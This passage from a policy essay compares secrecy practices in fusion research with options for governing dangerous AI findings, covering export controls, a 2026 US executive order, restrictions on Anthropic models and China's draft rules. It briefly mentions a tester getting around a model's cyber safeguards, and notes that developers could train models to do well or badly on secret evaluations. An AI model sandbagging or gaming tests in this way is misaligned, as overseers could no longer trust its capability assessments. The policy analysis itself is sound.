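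The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended voluntary prepublication review. Researchers would send the NSA their papers, and the agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part anyway, and the NSA seldom objected.

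In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish two new ciphers designed by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but someone who had received the paper for review passed it to John Gilmore, an activist, who put it on the internet. Voluntary review placed little burden on researchers while the agency had few objections, but it could not stop someone who already had a paper from releasing it.

A broader dispute over university research led to a more lasting policy. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American campuses, but in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that open science accounted for very little of the technology lost. In September 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If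 national security required control of federally funded research, agencies were to classify it rather than restrict it by other means.

The directive protects fundamental research, which it defines as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research. This covers a university cryptographer's paper but excludes most of the private work of AI companies, which chose secrecy long before any government asked for it. The directive also leaves existing statutes in place, and a later president could withdraw it.

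Export controls were the government's most serious attempt to restrict the publication of encryption code. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to send it abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued when officials told him he needed a licence. A federal court sided with him in 1996, as did an appeals panel in 1999, although the panel said it was not ruling that all software is speech. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which removed the panel's ruling as a precedent, and the government relaxed the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing. In a similar case that year, *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that judges should also consider what the code can do.

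The export controls on encryption also had practical problems. Foreign programmers wrote strong encryption of their own, and a traveller could take a printed book of American code abroad without the licence needed for the same code on a disk. To comply with the controls, American companies sold weakened products to foreign customers. In 2015, fifteen years after the policy ended, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weakened keys, which made Americans less safe.

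### Orders, requests and an unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to test the cyber capabilities of AI models on classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", whom they select together with officials. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models or clearance before publication.

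Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its newest models. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government believed a tester had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks, while Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

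Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the department's two grounds: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using them against every foreigner in the world. It also pointed to three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred.

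Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority at least plausible. He thought export law most clearly covered weights, because they are the technology itself, and might also cover dangerous answers from a model. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have mainly affected foreign employees, including some who could have repaired the safeguards. He doubted that export law covered remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A defender of the order could reply that legislatures sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt.

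An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued the government but dropped its case after Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the customer. The government had also ended the Progressive and Bernstein disputes before a higher court could decide them. This leaves the extent of its powers uncertain, which probably makes companies more cautious than a clear ruling would.

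The Commerce Department had given Anthropic an order, but other restrictions that summer were requests. The administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request to Anthropic. In it, Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Anthropic could in theory have refused, but its relations with the government were already poor.

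The voluntary framework was supposed to make this more regular. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported one exemption, for lower-cost open models. If that exemption depends on cost, it may cover more capable models each year as prices fall, even though nobody can recall open weights once they are released. A coalition from the left and right asked the administration to publish the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the big companies had read them while most open-source developers had not.

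Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (October 2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the NSA director's double role in setting the threshold and deciding which models cross it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

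The NSA has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to hide what the questions measure, and an adversary could learn what worries the agency. That reason does not explain why the procedure must be secret too. If participation were compulsory, the framework would probably fail the conditions that Mark and Scher describe, since applicants cannot read the standards and the executive order gives them no right to sue. Because it is voluntary, it avoids that challenge, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

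People can read what a rule requires, and somebody it harms can ask a court to strike it down. A request formally leaves the decision with the company, but it can still be unconstitutional. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent booksellers' suppliers notices about objectionable books, because the suppliers understood them as threats. In 2024 the court confirmed that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing someone else's speech. Finding a plaintiff is difficult, however. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue, and an outside cryptographer would have to prove that official pressure, rather than the company's own caution, had cut off her access. The NSA's denial that it had asked companies to stop studying everyday encryption would make that harder to prove.

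### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. This is narrower than the American order of June, which covered remote use of two models anywhere in the world. China also published its list as a draft, so companies could see what it covered before it became final.

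The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. American export rules similarly exclude published information. Both differ from the Atomic Energy Act, under which a new combination of public facts may still be secret. An exemption like this spares officials from guarding public information, which took up much of their time in ICF. But it also gives researchers a reason to publish a technique before officials add it to the list.

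The draft alone does not show how free Chinese researchers are. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, even though the final list has not taken effect. The Chinese government also has other powers over private research. Since 2021, companies have had to report security flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The NSA was reportedly considering a similar arrangement to see cryptographic findings first, but the Chinese requirement is a published legal duty.

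## Which fusion practices could be used for AI research

Most of the practices that governed inertial confinement fusion (ICF) could work for AI research without a new law like the Atomic Energy Act. AI companies could adopt several voluntarily, and the government could ask for others in its testing agreements. But some would work poorly for AI, because ICF officials relied on conditions in the weapons laboratories that AI companies do not always share.

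### Secrecy by default

Secrecy by default suited fusion research while the government employed nearly everyone who could make a discovery, but it was already working badly by 1969, when KMS Fusion entered the field from outside the government. The closest equivalent in AI is the NSA's reported plan to require clearances and to see code-breaking results first. Reuters (via Geo News) wrote that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

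AI does not meet the original condition, because private companies do the research, many of their staff are foreign, and competent rivals work abroad. In the same story, Christopher Soghoian correctly said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", but secrecy can be useful without a monopoly if it lasts long enough for people to replace whatever is broken. That justifies secrecy about a broken cipher when a replacement is ready, but not about AI research in general, which has no date by which secrecy would have achieved its purpose.

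Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues make a better argument for the default in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, which draws lessons for AI companies from how biologists, security researchers and nuclear officials handle dangerous information. Like the defenders of born secrecy, they point out that a company cannot take back what it has published. Silence can also do irreversible harm, though, so the difference between publishing and withholding is smaller than it looks. While a company stays silent about a weak cipher, people keep sending messages that an adversary can store and read later.

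Secrecy by default makes sense for a narrow class of results, mainly new attacks on widely used software or cryptography, and for a limited time. A company could keep any such result secret for the first few weeks while someone works out how serious it is. Applying the same default to all capability research would keep most of the field secret to protect a small part of it.

### A written guide

Officials could write classification guides for ICF because they knew the field well enough to list its sensitive facts, and they had thousands of trained reviewers to apply the guides. Even so, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued at least four bulletins on lasers in under two years. AI research moves faster than laser research did, so a similar list for AI would be out of date within months.

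A guide could instead sort results by kind. Wasil and colleagues describe one AI company that divides its internal information into secret (for named people), private (for a defined group) and public. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which marks information with one of four colours, from white (for anyone) to red (for the recipient alone). The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, has raised the idea of risk levels like those of biology laboratories, each with its own publication strategy.

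These schemes settle who may see a document, but someone still has to decide which class each result belongs in. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 suggests one usable rule. In July it published a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was reviewing as a possible post-quantum standard. According to CyberScoop, the weakness cut the scheme's effective key strength in half. Because HAWK was still a candidate, publishing the attack helped NIST to choose and put few people at risk. Anthropic did not publish the weaknesses it reported privately to the government, which were in cryptography already in use. A guide could say that researchers should publish attacks on candidates, but hold back attacks on systems in use until their owners have had a chance to respond.

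An adversary would learn little from a guide written by category, since every intelligence service already knows that an attack on banking encryption is valuable. Parts of the ICF guide were secret because a guide can show an adversary where to look, and exact thresholds could likewise go in a restricted annex. A public guide would also help small developers, most of whom have not seen the White House framework that the big companies have read. This seems the easiest of the seven practices to adopt, provided that the guide has an expiry date.

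### Review by a fixed date

Officials repeatedly reviewed inertial confinement fusion (ICF) without any deadline for deciding. The National Research Council proposed that anyone who wanted secrecy in the field should have to justify it, but only a weaker version reached the regulations.

AI companies could do better because they can attach a date to their own decisions. The Partnership on AI lists several ways to do this. In a timed release, the researchers announce in advance when they will publish. In a periodic evaluation, they announce only when they will reconsider whether to publish. In an evented release, they wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing the same work. An evented release follows the advice Albert Narath's group gave the Energy Department to keep watching what outsiders know.

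None of these practices will do much if the owner of the secret also runs the review. In ICF, one reluctant official could stall everything. The American government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it knows about, but Soghoian thinks the process is biased. He particularly doubts the NSA, which both protects communications and intercepts them. With that agency, he told Reuters, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield" making the decisions (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

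A fixed review date need not lead to publication, which matters because the date may arrive before people are ready. American and British authorities aim to finish upgrading to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), so a company that kept a promise to publish an attack in 2028 would harm anyone who had not yet upgraded. At a review, whoever wants more secrecy only has to give a reason and set the next date. The interval between reviews should depend on how quickly rivals catch up. If some of them are three months behind, an annual review is too slow and a quarterly one is about right.

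### Publishing the result and keeping the method

ICF scientists could safely publish the energy of a shot because it did not reveal the capsule's design, and hardly anyone had a laser with which to work backwards from it. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss reveals equally little. A mathematical weakness is harder to protect, because rivals who hear of it know that a search will succeed, and searching costs little compared with building a laser.

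Biologists have a version of the practice that fits AI better. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin, published the discovery without the genetic sequence, and gave the sequence to colleagues who could quickly develop an antitoxin. ICF had no equivalent group that could use withheld details to develop a defense against the hydrogen bomb. Software and cryptography do have people who can fix the flaws that research exposes, and they should get the details first.

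Partial publication can go wrong in two ways. The Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical organisation that withholds some of its research but misjudges which parts are safe to release, and a student reconstructs the whole system from what it published. Something close to this happened with GPT-2. The opposite error is to publish so little that nobody knows what to do. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's notice of 2 December came with guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites. Outsiders had to guess at the rest, and Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley. Soghoian records that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and that the problem was a long-term priority, not an emergency.

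Neither error is a reason to publish everything. The government could have kept the method secret and still said on the first day which standards were unaffected and roughly how long people had. The companies released some of this information three days later, and it was of little use to an attacker. The practice is sound for AI if the publisher first works out what defenders need to know and only then decides what to leave out.

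### Assessment before anyone builds the machine

The Department of Energy could study the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in advance because it knew roughly what the laser would do, had years before construction finished, and was under pressure from Congress. An AI company could publish a similar study before a large training run, but it would know much less, because developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it after training. Developers also train new models often, whereas the department built one NIF.

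A company can decide in advance how it will respond to each level of ability. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a threshold is a small assessment written in advance. It would be more convincing if outsiders could comment on it first.

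Companies also have a reason to judge their own projects kindly. Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic, both then approaching a sale of shares, as trying to reassure governments and Wall Street at the same time. The department had a similar conflict of interest in 1995 because it wanted the laser. Its study was useful largely because it published a draft, and opponents such as the Natural Resources Defense Council found the weak points. Their comments didn't stop NIF, but they put the arguments about Japan and new warhead designs on record.

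The timing of an assessment also matters. Policy Gradients' *Control Failure*, from a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, argues that rules tied to a model's release will miss harm from models that a company uses only internally. The cryptographic findings support this, because researchers made them with unreleased models, and a government check just before release would have come after the discovery. The NIF practice is therefore worth copying only if companies repeat the assessment, and do it before their own staff start using a model for sensitive research.

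### Panels that can see the secrets

The panel that reported on fusion targets in 2013 had government clearances and permission to publish all its conclusions, and it was appointed by a body other than the Energy Department or a laboratory. Many cryptographers could report on AI findings in the same way, but they would also need permission to publish all their conclusions.

ONCD (the White House's cyber office), NSA and CISA wrote in their 2 December statement that they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies". So the public's reassurance comes mainly from the agencies and the firms that made the discoveries. Soghoian says the outsiders who know the details have sworn secrecy, so they resemble the 2013 panel but without its report.

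Biology has a closer precedent than fusion. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which has up to 25 members from fields such as molecular biology, public health and defence. In 2011 the board reviewed a paper on a form of bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals, and recommended that the authors remove critical details of their method. Leading researchers then voluntarily paused such work for a year while scientists and officials wrote new safety standards. The journal Science eventually published the paper. Wasil and colleagues think the episode provided useful time, but note that the board can only advise, and that some scientists have said they would have published a paper whatever the board recommended.

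Anyone who accepts secret briefings may stop being an independent critic. Few people can judge an attack on a cipher, and many of them work for the companies or the government. An expert who wants more briefings also has a reason to soften any criticism. The remedy is to settle the terms before the panel sees anything. The panel should publish all its conclusions and any dissent, and the company and the NSA should be able to delete only the method of attack. Known critics should read the draft, as they did in 2013.

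Unlike in ICF, a panel reviewing AI findings may not need clearances while the findings remain private property, so companies could admit foreign cryptographers under confidentiality agreements. The Partnership on AI proposed a pool of experts on roughly these terms, with a neutral organisation inviting the right ones for each case. An American clearance requirement would rule out that option. Panel review is the ICF practice that would help most in the dispute over cryptography, because a panel could check much of what people are now arguing about.

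### Access for outside users

Visiting astronomers can use NIF and take home their data while the laser stays in California. Similarly, outside researchers can use an AI model on its developer's computers and get results without getting the weights. Controlled access no longer restricts who can use the model once the weights have been released or leaked.

An astronomer given a day on the laser has to run the experiment the laboratory approved, but a person with access to a model can ask it anything, so a developer has to screen requests as well as people. Some companies that sell synthetic DNA already do both. They check the customer, then check that the sequence does not encode a dangerous pathogen the customer has no authority to handle. The American guidance on this screening dates from 2010 and is voluntary.

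Access restrictions lose their value with time. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations in April 2026, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up in finding bugs in "something like six months". He still called the scheme "really necessary". A restriction can be useful even if its advantage is short-lived, because six months is long enough to fix many bugs and a company that expects a deadline can plan for it.

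Deciding who qualifies is harder. The Partnership on AI points out that anyone can claim to be working on defences, and that checking such claims takes resources and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. People might accept limits on model weights more readily if companies promised in return to share whatever is clearly safe, such as access for safety researchers.

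Developers can also set different levels of access for different abilities, so that a fault in one does not shut down the rest. In June, the government's order against Anthropic led to two models going offline worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued for options between those two extremes. One option might have been to suspend the models' cyber abilities for everyone except vetted users.

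### What others have proposed

In 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute held public meetings with the Partnership on AI and made recommendations on publishing AI research, including tools for making publication decisions, a network of peers, and a statement of broader impacts in each paper. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

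This audience made sense when most important AI results passed through a conference, where a reviewer could challenge a paper before it came out. But the cryptographic findings of 2026 went from company researchers to the government without being submitted to a conference. The Partnership on AI did foresee that a company might adopt a restrictive policy in the name of responsibility when it really wants to protect its intellectual property, a problem that has since become more serious.

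Wasil and colleagues proposed that companies set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, made up of people from their safety and security teams, with a questionnaire to complete before the company publishes a result or shares a model. This resembles the system of in-house reviewers at the weapons laboratories, and it is open to the problem that the Energy Department's working group described in 1992. The security staff on the board and the executives above them, who want to sell the model, will each judge the danger by their own interests. Wasil and colleagues concede that a company could game any of their suggestions, and they would welcome efforts to apply them beyond a single laboratory.

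Their third idea, a private repository in which companies store time-stamped findings, would serve much the same purpose as the hashes that Anthropic published for unfixed software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly, but they are not publishing exact dates. If an independent body held the record, a panel could check the claim and announce only whether it was true. Researchers would benefit too, because they can now lose credit for a discovery if they have no way to register it without publishing.

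Proposals from 2026 give outsiders a larger role. Policy Gradients calls for regulators with technical expertise. It also mentions a marketplace of independent verification organisations, which Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, has advocated, and a self-regulatory body like those in finance. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) also argues for independent oversight. Permanent bodies would have an advantage over the fusion panels, which met only when the department had a question for them. But in a marketplace a company might choose the most lenient verifier, whereas the 2013 panel did not have to compete for its client.

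In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where "fusion" means pooling information. She describes the June episode as a "pickup game" in which the government and the company made up rules as they went along, with no shared facts. She worries more about biological misuse. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and people already have channels for discussing them, but the government and AI companies have no established way to share information about biological misuse.

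ICF officials had less need of such a centre, because one government held both the secrets and the intelligence on foreign programmes. An AI company knows what its model can do, but the government knows more about who would like to misuse it. The 1992 working group wanted officials to consider how much a given fact would help an adversary before they classified anything, and a centre would help because this is hard to judge without both kinds of knowledge. It would also be one more place where agencies and large companies share information that the public can't see, so it ought to have a panel that publishes alongside it.

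### Three invented results

The table applies the seven practices, with the changes suggested above, to three discoveries that an American company might make in one year: a way to train models for a third of the usual cost, a test showing that its newest model finds serious software flaws, and a theorem that weakens a widely used cipher.

| Practice | Cheaper training method | Test showing that a model finds flaws | Theorem that weakens a cipher |
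|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy by default | No | For each flaw, until its repair | For the proof, for a fixed period |
| Written guide | Trade secret, if the company says so | Publish the score, hold the flaws | Publish a warning, hold the proof |
| Fixed review | When rivals seem to have it | As each repair is ready | Every three months |
| General result only | The size of the saving | The score and test conditions | The urgency and what to replace |
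| Advance assessment | Before using it on a much larger model | Before staff use the model widely | Before more research of the same kind |
| Outside panel | Only if the company pleads safety | Checks the test | Checks the proof and the warning |
| Controlled access | Little use | Vetted defenders first | Vetted cryptographers only |

The training method is the hardest to judge. If secrecy is what has to be justified, the company should publish, since the method is not a means of attack and would help universities. But Wasil and colleagues think that one influential paper on training may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful models, and the main worry is the least careful of those groups. Secrecy would probably not preserve the company's advantage for long. If training costs fell as fast as the 13-fold yearly drop that Epoch AI estimated for reaching a given benchmark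 score, everybody would have a threefold saving in about five months anyway. This is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI's estimate was for the cost of answering test questions. The company alone would decide, and it would very likely keep the method secret for commercial reasons. That is legitimate, but the company should not call it a safety measure unless it lets a panel examine the claim.

The practices lead to nearly the same result for the software test. Maintainers are told about the flaws, vetted defenders get the model, and the public sees the score. The only real conflict is over whether to release the test questions. Outsiders need them to check the result, but a developer who has them can train a model to do well or badly on the test. Having a panel see the questions and publish its opinion would resolve most of this conflict. The developer would decide who has access, and each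 maintainer would have a say in when to announce a repair. The NSA's director would decide whether the model counts as one that the government wants to test.

Almost everyone would agree to withhold the theorem's proof and warn the public. They would disagree about naming the cipher, because the name would help both a hospital and an attacker. Naming it seems right when a replacement is ready. Once officials have told people which systems to remove, a capable attacker can narrow down which cipher is broken, so keeping the name secret mainly hinders the hospital.

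The quarterly review would face a different difficulty, because publishing the proof would never be completely harmless. Even after every user had moved to a new cipher, someone who had recorded old messages could still use the proof to decrypt them. By then, though, the states most likely to have recorded the messages would also have had years to find the weakness themselves.

Nobody has clear authority over the whole decision. The company owns the theorem, and the NSA wants to see it first. NIST sets the civilian standards, and the Commerce Department has historically guarded against the spread of American cryptography, as Geo News notes. NIST would be the best of these to decide whether to name the cipher, because civilian users depend on its standards and codebreaking is not its job. But NIST would need the company's proof and the NSA's judgement of who else might have it, and for now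 it would have to rely on both to share voluntarily.
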